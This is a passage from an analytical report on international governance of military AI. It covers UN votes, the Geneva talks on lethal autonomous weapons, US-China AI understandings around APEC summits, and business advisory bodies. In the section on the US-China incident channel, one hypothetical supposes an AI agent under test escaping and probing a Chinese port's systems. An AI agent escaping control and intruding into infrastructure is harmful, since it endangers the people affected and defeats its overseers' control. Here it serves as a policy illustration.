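Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has been steady. In the full Assembly it rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, and fell to 164 in 2025. The most important change is that the United States, which neither opposed the 2023 draft nor abstained, voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. China abstained in all three votes on autonomous weapons in the table.

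The nuclear resolution divided governments far more. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against the resolution, although the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The four may have objected to the demand's wording, which applies it "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", an aim that nuclear powers treat warily. They may also object to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals at all, so their votes do not show that they want to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

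### The expert talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Campaigners' favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it and had 111 parties in May 2026. Unlike APEC and the G7, the CCW can therefore produce binding law on a new technology.

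The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, which they treat as giving every state a veto. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the group failed to agree on a report for that year's review conference, and the chair published a summary instead, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021). Two years later the group agreed on a report, which campaigners called "meaningless" in Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023).

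Later in 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same document as those that opposed one. The Dutch delegation in Geneva, which chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

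Meanwhile, the wider convention was barely functioning. Russia used the consensus rule to obstruct the parties' 2024 meeting, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The experts still met for 30 days over three years and adopted their text on 4 September 2026.

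### What the experts agreed

The agreed elements define a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator stepping in, and that can kill. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the particular target and the time. States should use such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, as 日本時事新聞 reported, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. States should also set suitable limits on the types of target and on the length and area of the operation, be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

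These are much more specific than anything in APEC's AI texts, but weaker than the drafts. In its last session, the group deleted references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria's delegate told the parties a few days later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Belgium had already warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

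### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. In August, ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called the conference the clearest available path to binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

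Governments proposed different kinds of agreement and different timetables. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that governments could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Another proposal set a slower timetable, with a protocol by 2028.

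Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, described how the protocol proposal was weakened over the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By his account, "protocol" first became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the text still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold has an interest in blaming the two powers, but the adopted decision matches the end of his account, and it leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

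The parties gave the expert group until 2028, the date in the slower plan from the treaty's supporters, and ten days of meetings a year, the number in the American plan. They also endorsed the September elements. The president of the conference, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". In his favor, the group now has to write the instrument itself, where before it only had to list what one might contain. However, the group's 2021 mandate, in United Nations (2022), already asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". After five years of talks, the new mandate still uses the verb "elaborate" but replaces "measures" with "an instrument".

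### Who judges whether control is meaningful

Hardly any government at the Geneva talks argues that weapons should operate without human control. Russia's delegate called human control an important part of complying with the law of war at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments disagree over the phrase "meaningful human control", which the ICRC wants binding rules to preserve, and over who decides whether an army has met that standard.

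A gun on a warship can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. The sailor switches the gun on, knows what it will fire at, and can switch it off. By contrast, a drone could circle a town for six hours and attack anything its software classifies as a military vehicle. Its operator would choose the town and the type of target, but would not know which vehicle the drone would hit or when.

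If meaningful control requires a person to approve every target, neither weapon meets the requirement, and navies lose a defence against missiles. Both could meet it if a person only has to set limits beforehand. Many governments want something in between, with more control where civilians are nearby and less over open sea. The group's chair wrote a background paper on this idea, using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

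In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC argues that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A commander without that knowledge can hardly judge whether an attack will spare civilians. Austria adds that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

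The United States replied in its working paper that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia accepts the principle of control but told the September meeting that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves. The army that uses a weapon would then also judge whether its control was sufficient. Supporters of the phrase want a treaty to define "meaningful" because a definition would give other states a standard to hold that army to, and opponents resist it for the same reason.

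Military advantage makes the disagreement harder to settle. A drone that waits for a person's approval is slower than one that does not, and it stops working if the enemy jams its radio link. An army that accepts the stricter standard could therefore lose to one that ignores it, as in the racing table in the first section. Outsiders would also struggle to detect cheating, because the same drone can wait for approval or not, depending on its software.

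A simple model shows what the consensus rule does to such a dispute. Put the strength of a rule on a scale from 0, meaning existing law only, to 10, meaning that a person must approve every target. Suppose each state likes a rule less the further it lies from the strength it prefers, p. The state will then accept anything up to 2p, because a stronger rule would be further from its wishes than no new rule at all. The strongest rule that can win consensus is

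2 × (the lowest p among the parties).

If 127 states prefer a strength of 8 and one prefers 1, the group can agree on at most 2. If that one state prefers 0, the group cannot agree on any new rule. A majority vote would produce 8 in both cases.

In practice, a state that blocks everything may drive the others to negotiate without it. Russia told the September meeting that the CCW was the best place for this subject and that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. It therefore has a reason to accept weak texts to keep the talks going, which may be why the group keeps producing documents. The September text fits this pattern because it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, which Russia already held to apply in full. The ICRC complained that the experts had confirmed general principles but had not agreed on what to prohibit.

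### Weapons without their models

The talks still cover subjects that the economic forums avoid. The Geneva group's mandate calls for legal, military and technological expertise, and REAIM deals directly with chains of command. APEC's digital ministers do not discuss how long an armed drone may search for targets, and the G7's finance ministers have no authority over missile crews.

General-purpose models mostly fall outside both tracks. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it does not cover a model that helps someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The definition agreed in September also excludes a model that recommends targets if an officer chooses the target and the time. Armies may well use frontier models this way, and the danger is that an officer will approve whatever the software suggests. The passage on automation bias is relevant to that danger, but it applies only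 to weapons that meet the definition.

Companies that build the models have little part in the expert group's talks. When its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thanked contributors, he named states, the UN, the ICRC, other international organisations, civil society and academia, but did not mention industry. A treaty between states does not need companies to sign it, and arms makers would have an interest in weak rules. But developers know best how their models fail, and the deletion of "design and development" removed the stages at which they could do most to prevent failures. In den Bosch said that measures to reduce risk still apply at various stages of a weapon's life, so the text does not ignore these stages altogether. REAIM is more open, and its A Coruña text invites industry as well as states to act on the principles.

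The ICRC has begun to connect the two subjects. After the November conference, it argued for a treaty partly by citing signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users. The same concern had brought governments to Bletchley Park three years earlier.

### Harder questions, and not much more agreement

On this record, security forums do not seem to achieve more than economic ones. The Geneva talks have produced no binding rule since they began in 2014, while the OECD's definition of an AI system entered European law within months of its revision. Neither of the two leading AI powers endorsed the text of the third REAIM summit. Military AI so far gives little support to the first section's prediction that restraint problems would be handled better in security forums, if they were handled well anywhere.

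Defenders can reply that the comparison is unfair because the military questions are harder. Governments lose nothing by agreeing on a definition for software regulators, whereas Russia is fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal. A modest text on when a machine may kill could be worth more than a unanimous one on digital skills. The other UN votes also suggest that civilian subjects aren't always easier. In November 2026, a draft on the UN's role in governing non-military AI passed its committee by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

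The reply explains why there is no treaty, but it doesn't make the texts any stronger. The parts every state accepted in September were a definition and a restatement of existing law, which were easy to agree on, while the new prohibitions were disputed and dropped. Military officials got about as far with the restraint problem as trade officials would have, though they did write down what a limit could look like.

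States that want stricter rules could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, when they agreed a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be much stricter, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons. Binding treaties can also lose support. When the General Assembly endorsed the landmine treaty again in December 2025, several countries reportedly intended to leave it.

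### Durability

Repetition is the easiest test for the texts on military AI to meet. The First Committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons four years in a row, and the A Coruña text explicitly builds on those from The Hague and Seoul. The REAIM summits may have ended, though. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth and argued that any successor would have to move beyond outcome documents.

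The expert group has by far the clearest responsibility. It will meet in March and August 2027 and must report in 2028. The parties approved one additional full-time post in the convention's small support unit. A ten-day round of meetings is expected to cost $348,700, far less than armies spend on drones. REAIM and the American declaration have no comparable body.

None of the texts requires states to report under their own names on how they control their weapons. The closest they come is the promise made in A Coruña to share information where national security allows. Recorded votes show how countries' positions change, as the United States' did between 2023 and 2025, but not what their forces do in the field.

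No state is known to have given up a weapon because of these talks. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. In the same statement, it asked for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, because it thought agreement among all countries with advanced technology mattered more.

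## Talks between US and Chinese leaders around APEC

The American and Chinese presidents have met in the week of APEC's annual summit four years in a row, and at least three of those meetings dealt with military matters that APEC itself does not discuss. The summit gives them the occasion they need to meet. To agree on military AI, they have to persuade only each other, whereas any of 128 governments can block a rule on it at the Geneva talks.

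In 2023, when San Francisco hosted APEC, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume high-level contacts between their armed forces. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, China had suspended those contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2024 the two presidents discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

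China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported. The leaders did not sign a joint text, but each government put the commitment in writing. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The promise was probably easy to make, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other side did. It may still be useful. A general who suspects the enemy has automated its launch orders has a reason to automate his own, to avoid responding too slowly, and a public denial from both presidents weakens that reason.

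The Lima wording covers only the final decision, though, and doesn't limit how much of the work before it a military can hand to AI. Suppose an AI system reads the radar data, estimates a 95 percent chance that missiles are on their way and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to act would formally keep control but have little to go on except the system's advice.

Biden had two months left in office when he made the promise in Lima, so another administration would have to keep it. Neither government has withdrawn the Lima statement, but they do not appear to have repeated it together since. It is missing from China's list of what Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 and from the declaration that both men issued with Vladimir Putin that November. In December 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, although it may have objected to other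 parts of the text.

### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, months before APEC. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called that summit the likely first of four meetings that year. Xi went to Washington in September, Trump went to Shenzhen for APEC in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

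Trade officials prepared the AI agreement that came out of the September visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns that day, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of consultations also covered tariff cuts.

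It was a first only for that mechanism, since American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. The White House's account of Lima referred to a "candid and constructive dialogue". The new talks have a new name and are led by different ministries, so they look more like a fresh start than a second session of the Geneva talks.

The leaders then confirmed the dialogue, in which the countries exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

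The channel would help if, for example, an AI agent under test at an American company escaped and began probing the computers of a Chinese port during a dispute over Taiwan. Engineers in China would see an attack from American servers. If Washington called at once, explained the accident and said how to block the agent, Beijing would be less likely to retaliate. Both governments gain from a working channel, so setting one up is a coordination problem.

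Using the channel honestly is harder. A government that reports an accident reveals what its companies are building and how badly they control it. It will not report an accident if the AI agent involved belongs to an intelligence service. The channel would therefore work best for accidents that neither side wanted and that the other side would soon notice anyway. These may also be the accidents most likely to start a crisis.

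Progress since September has been slow or private. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that the countries "are establishing" the channel. Both governments had scheduled another session for November, but by early December nobody appears to have reported a date, delegates or an outcome. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session.

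### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi held bilateral talks on 19 November, the last day of the APEC summit. Afterwards, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the leaders' meeting the same day, he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can consistently want an understanding with its main rival and oppose global rules.

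China published its version within hours. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the May summit. On AI, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi told Trump that the countries should coordinate more closely, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The report presents the action plan as agreed but the AI remarks only as Xi's opinion.

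Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the Trump administration now uses for all AI.

Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The lack of a text matters more than usual because Bessent described the agreement in two ways that differ in meaning. He referred to "any military decisions", but also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

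If a general approved an operation with two hundred drones that each picked their own targets, that approval would satisfy the wording on major operations. The wording on any decision would require a person to be involved every time a drone chose a target, and an automatic gun defending a ship against missiles might also violate it. The narrower wording would require almost nothing of either army, and the broader wording goes further than anything the Geneva talks have produced. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who watches a screen but cannot intervene in time.

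### Comparing the two accounts

The table compares the American and Chinese statements from September and November. The September wording comes from the two governments' own lists of results, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted side by side.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
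| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| AI in general (Shenzhen) | Trump: some joint guardrails needed, no details | Xi: prevent risks, keep AI always under human control |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent: humans always involved | Nothing in writing |
| Chips | Bessent: China can buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200 | Xi, in September: the countries should not "guard against each other" |

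The September rows match almost word for word, so officials must have agreed on the wording before either government published. However, the White House also announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while China's list still called it AI. The Shenzhen rows do not match at all. Trump's guardrails could mean almost anything, while Xi's phrase repeats his position from September, when he told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

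The May summit had followed the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the accounts of that summit and found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington stressing deals and Beijing stressing a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which also describes Shenzhen. Trump could present an achievement to voters, and Xi could present himself as the leader who wants AI controlled, without either having to settle what drones may do.

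The ambiguity may be defensible, because presidents can agree on a principle in an afternoon, while lawyers could argue for years over the word "involved", as the Geneva experts have over "meaningful". But someone must then turn the principle into instructions for officers, and a Treasury secretary on a business channel cannot do that.

### The declaration with Russia

Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a written declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reforming the United Nations, supplying refined petroleum, limiting the reach of the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread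 of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI. A line on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted the fourth point, and the United States and China had already accepted one in Lima. Russia, which voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, may have objected, or nobody may have proposed it. The leaders instead repeated a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, which shows that a short formula can last for decades if governments keep repeating it. The Lima sentence is just as short, but governments have not yet repeated it in the same way.

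In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, the political scientist Zhu (2026) found that the declaration contains general principles but no specific measures to reduce nuclear risks. That is fair, but later officials can at least cite the declaration's text, whereas Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview.

### What an economic summit contributes

Most obviously, the APEC summit gives the US and Chinese leaders a set date to meet. A president who visits a rival's capital needs a reason and usually some results to justify the trip, but one who attends APEC can meet the other leader and describe the trip as being about trade. In 2025 the summit gave Trump and Xi a reason to be in South Korea. They met at an air base there, and Trump left before the summit opened.

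In September, the two countries promised to support each other as hosts of APEC and the G20, and each leader said he intended to attend the other's meeting, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The meetings would give the leaders two more chances to talk before the end of the year.

It is hard to know how much APEC mattered in 2026, since two state visits had already brought the leaders together and one of them led to the AI dialogue. APEC probably mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when neither president made a state visit to the other and the summit was their main chance to meet. A regularly scheduled summit is most valuable when relations are bad, because neither side then wants to be the one to ask for a meeting.

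The economic setting also means that the two countries negotiate trade concessions alongside AI. In September they worked on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to buy American coal, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). China's list of eight results puts the AI dialogue after tariffs and drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

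In theory, trade could help to hold an AI agreement together. In the racing table from the first section, a country caught cheating loses 1 in every later year. Now suppose that the two countries also have a trade deal worth L a year to each of them, and that the cheat loses it too. Cheating then does not pay as long as

ψ × (1 + L) × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1,

where ψ is again the chance of detection and δ the weight a government gives to next year. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a trade deal worth 4 a year lowers the δ required from 0.91 to about 0.67, so a much less patient government would keep its word.

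The link also works in the other direction. A quarrel over soybeans or rare earths can end the trade deal, and the AI promise may go with it although nobody cheated. If that happens with probability q each year, the condition in this example becomes

δ × (1−q) ≥ 0.67.

When q, the chance of a quarrel, is 10 percent, the linked agreement needs a δ, or level of patience, of at least 0.74, which is still lower than the 0.91 an AI agreement needs on its own. When q rises above about 27 percent, the linked agreement needs more patience than the AI agreement alone. When q reaches one in three, no government is patient enough to sustain the linked agreement. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, which does not suggest that either side thinks a quarrel is unlikely.

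The arithmetic also works only if a country would give up its trade deal over a suspected violation. Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington would raise tariffs, and so prices for its own consumers, because it believed, with little proof, that some Chinese drones had attacked without human approval.

### Chips, Taiwan and the allies

When leaders negotiate AI safety alongside trade, either side can tie cooperation on safety to other things it wants. China wants advanced chips, which determine how powerful a model its companies can train. CSIS interpreted Xi's language about strategic stability in May as an effort to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A Chinese negotiator could therefore offer cooperation on AI incidents in return for looser controls on chips, and an American president eager for a deal might accept.

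That did not happen in Shenzhen. Three days before the talks, the Commerce Department moved to tighten controls, including on data centres in other countries where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He also argued that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

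The harm so far has been to the credibility of chip controls. Companies and allies can no longer easily tell whether a given control exists because a chip is dangerous or because it is useful in a negotiation. Trump had already said that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip", according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that favours firm support for Taiwan. In September an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion was still awaiting White House review.

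America's allies had reason to worry about such bargains because they were not part of the talks. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia belong to APEC, so their leaders could at least be in the same city, but the European allies were not at the summit at all. Zhu thought that observers who had feared Trump would sell out allies to Xi and Putin must have been relieved by the result. Even so, it would have been better for the allies to be consulted than to be relieved afterward.

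The incident channel also leaves out other countries. If a Chinese model disrupted a power grid in Germany, or a British company's agent got into a Chinese bank's systems, Germany or Britain would have to rely on Washington to pass on a message. But a line between two governments is quicker to set up and easier to keep secret than one between twenty, and this one includes both leading AI powers, whereas the G7 does not include China.

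### Who will carry it on

The incident channel and the dialogue have been repeated more than the agreements of Lima and Shenzhen. Both governments included the channel and the dialogue in their September lists, and Bessent mentioned them again in November. No official text has mentioned the understanding on military decisions a second time, and the Miami meeting will be the first good opportunity to do so.

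Bessent and China's commerce ministry run the trade consultations that include the AI dialogue, though neither commands the armed forces. This arrangement gives the dialogue a regular meeting and ministers whom both presidents listen to, but it also ties it to the success or failure of the trade talks. Separately, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and the published description of the memorandum does not mention AI.

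Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the stability between the countries more durable. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the channels announced in May uncertain. China cut off military contacts over Taiwan in 2022, when an accident would have been especially dangerous, and it could do the same to an AI channel.

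No one reports on any of this under their own name. That is reasonable for a crisis line, because a government would make fewer calls if it expected them to become public. Military promises could be more open, because a government could publish its rules on which decisions a person has to approve without revealing how any weapon works. Neither government has offered to do so as part of these talks.

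Neither country is known to have given up an advantage. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding, and the chip controls of the same week suggest that the understanding has not reduced that competition. The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of cooperation if one government used it to admit an embarrassing failure in its own laboratories before the other noticed, though outsiders might not hear about such a call for years.

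## How business takes part and what it changes

Trump and Xi negotiated through officials, and no company had a formal seat in their talks. Most of the other forums have an official body through which companies advise governments. These bodies put their requests in writing, so anyone can compare what companies asked for with what governments adopted.

### Seats, letters and signatures

Business takes part in APEC through the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC), which the leaders set up in 1995. Each leader may appoint up to three members from the private sector. The members meet four times a year, write a report to the leaders and discuss it with them at the annual summit. According to ABAC's *Report to APEC Economic Leaders* (2025), no other non-governmental body has an official role in the leaders' meeting.

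The leaders choose the council's members, so it reflects each government's idea of business. In 2025 it included a deputy chairman of Huawei, the head of the computer maker Acer, several bankers and the chair of a New Zealand cheese company. Russia's members included the head of its sovereign wealth fund. The only American was the president of the National Center for APEC, a business association, and nobody came from an American AI developer. The host economy supplies the chair, who in 2026 was Li Fanrong, the head of Sinochem, a state-owned chemicals group.

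ABAC also works below the leaders' level. It joined APEC's trade and investment committee in Guangzhou in February 2026, according to APEC's *CTI Chair's Report* (2026), and it writes to ministers before they meet. Xinhua's *APEC Business Advisory Council 2026 meetings produce 14 outcome documents* (2026) reported that ABAC's four meetings that year produced 14 documents.

The APEC CEO Summit, held alongside the leaders' meeting, is much larger and looser. *APEC CEO Summit shows why dialogue still beats barriers* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 political and business leaders attended in Shenzhen in November 2026, including some from 13 economies outside APEC. According to *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative* (People's Daily Online, 2026), the summit released a "Shenzhen initiative", the first outcome document of this kind in its 30-year history. The initiative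 calls for an open regional economy, better connections and inclusive growth through technological innovation. A gathering of that size can hardly negotiate a text, so the initiative is better evidence of what the organisers wanted than of what the region's companies want.

Business at OECD represents national employers' and industry federations at the OECD, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee has the same formal standing. A separate council represents civil society in the OECD's work on digital policy. IBM and Microsoft used Business at OECD to join the experts who drafted the OECD's AI principles. The unions were also consulted, but did not get the compulsory testing they had asked for.

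Business takes part in the G7 mainly through the Business 7 (B7), a group of employers' federations such as Medef in France, Keidanren in Japan and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The B7 has spoken for business in G7 debates since 2007, according to Medef's *Le Sommet du B7 2026 se tiendra les 10 et 11 juin* (2026). Digital trade associations have their own group, the Tech7, which presents recommendations to the digital ministers. TECHNATION's *2026 TECH7 Joint Declaration* (2026) lists nine subjects, from cybersecurity to skills.

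| Forum | How companies take part | Who chooses them | Formal place for unions or civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | ABAC's report and dialogue with leaders | The leaders | None in the leaders' meeting |
| OECD | Business at OECD | National business federations | Yes, for both |
| G7 | B7 and Tech7 recommendations | Employers' federations and trade associations | Yes, through groups such as the Labour 7 |
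| Safety summits | Companies sign their own pledges | The host invites them | By invitation |
| Geneva weapons talks | No business channel | – | Campaign groups and the ICRC attend as observers |

The leading AI developers have mostly bypassed these channels. They signed pledges in their own names at the safety summits, and three of their chief executives joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Evian. A chief executive at such a lunch can ask for what one company wants without the request being published, whereas an employers' federation has to find a position that suits steelmakers, supermarkets and software firms.

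### APEC: what ABAC asked for and got

ABAC's 2025 report makes requests on trade, energy and health as well as AI. The table compares its main AI requests with the AI Initiative that the leaders adopted the day after meeting ABAC's members in Gyeongju.

| ABAC's request, 2025 | APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in data centres, computing and power grids for AI | One of the initiative's three goals | Adopted |
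| Prepare workers for AI | Training and retraining encouraged | Adopted |
| Make AI infrastructure sustainable, with low-emission energy | "Resilient" infrastructure that uses energy efficiently | Softened |
| Share computing power between economies | "Explore mutually beneficial partnerships" to close gaps in AI capacity | Softened |
| Broker a "middle way" on AI regulation and help rules converge | Voluntary exchange of policies, with members' different approaches acknowledged | Softened |
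| Modernise laws on accountability and transparency in AI | No counterpart | Ignored |
| Create special visas for AI and digital workers | No counterpart | Ignored |

The leaders also responded to ABAC by name. It had asked them to acknowledge its declaration on sustainable AI infrastructure, and in APEC's initiative they "note" its work towards investment in secure and resilient infrastructure. That sentence leaves out the word "sustainable", which is in the title of ABAC's declaration.

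On regulation, the business council wanted more than the governments gave it. ABAC described a position between "highly restrictive and laissez-faire approaches" and wanted APEC to help members' rules converge. It also used the word "safe" about AI, which the leaders' initiative never does. As Taiwan News reported, what the summit adopted did not mention AI regulation. ABAC still warned against regulation that would stifle innovation, and its support for convergence fits business interests, since a company that sells in 21 economies gains from having one set of requirements. But its position is evidence against the view that APEC's AI texts are weak because of business.

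ABAC's first request in 2025 was about trade rather than AI. It wanted the leaders to reaffirm free trade and the principles of the World Trade Organization (WTO), but their declaration mentioned neither. The National Center for APEC nevertheless credits the declaration with growing momentum to update the WTO, perhaps because the Center was summarising the ministers' texts along with the leaders'. It also reports that the ministers endorsed an ABAC-led centre for paperless trade, which was a clearer success.

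ABAC wrote to the digital ministers on 9 July 2026, two weeks before they met in Chengdu. ABAC (2026) had examined fourteen uses of AI in traditional industries and concluded that adoption depends less on sophisticated technology than on trusted data, suitable regulation, skills and wide access. It asked for common data standards, help for small firms, better electricity planning for data centres, and predictable approval of products that use AI.

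The ministers' statement, APEC (2026), covers small firms, skills, data flows and online scams, all of which were in the letter. But officials usually negotiate most of a ministerial text before the ministers arrive, so a letter sent two weeks earlier can't have done much to shape it. ABAC may have influenced the drafts in earlier meetings.

ABAC's report to the leaders called for governance frameworks that encourage innovation and support the responsible development of AI and quantum technologies (ABAC, 2026). In the autumn the leaders moved away from this language, and the English text of their Shenzhen Outlook mostly avoided the term "AI", although both business and the host wanted governments to discuss it by name.

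### The B7 and Evian

The B7 adopted its recommendations in Paris on 10 June 2026, five days before the Evian summit, according to Agence Europe's *Trade barriers, security of supply, financial stability*. The G7's digital ministers had already issued their declaration on 29 May (G7, 2026). The section on AI adoption in the B7's *Business at Crossroads* (2026) has eight recommendations, and other sections also cover AI.

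| B7 request, 10 June 2026 | Digital ministers, 29 May | Leaders' growth statement, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to support the Hiroshima AI Process | Revised reporting framework commended | Absent |
| Avoid fragmented national AI rules | Talks on making risk assessments comparable | Absent |
| A platform for small firms, with a self-assessment tool | A readiness tool for small firms, developed with the OECD | Absent |
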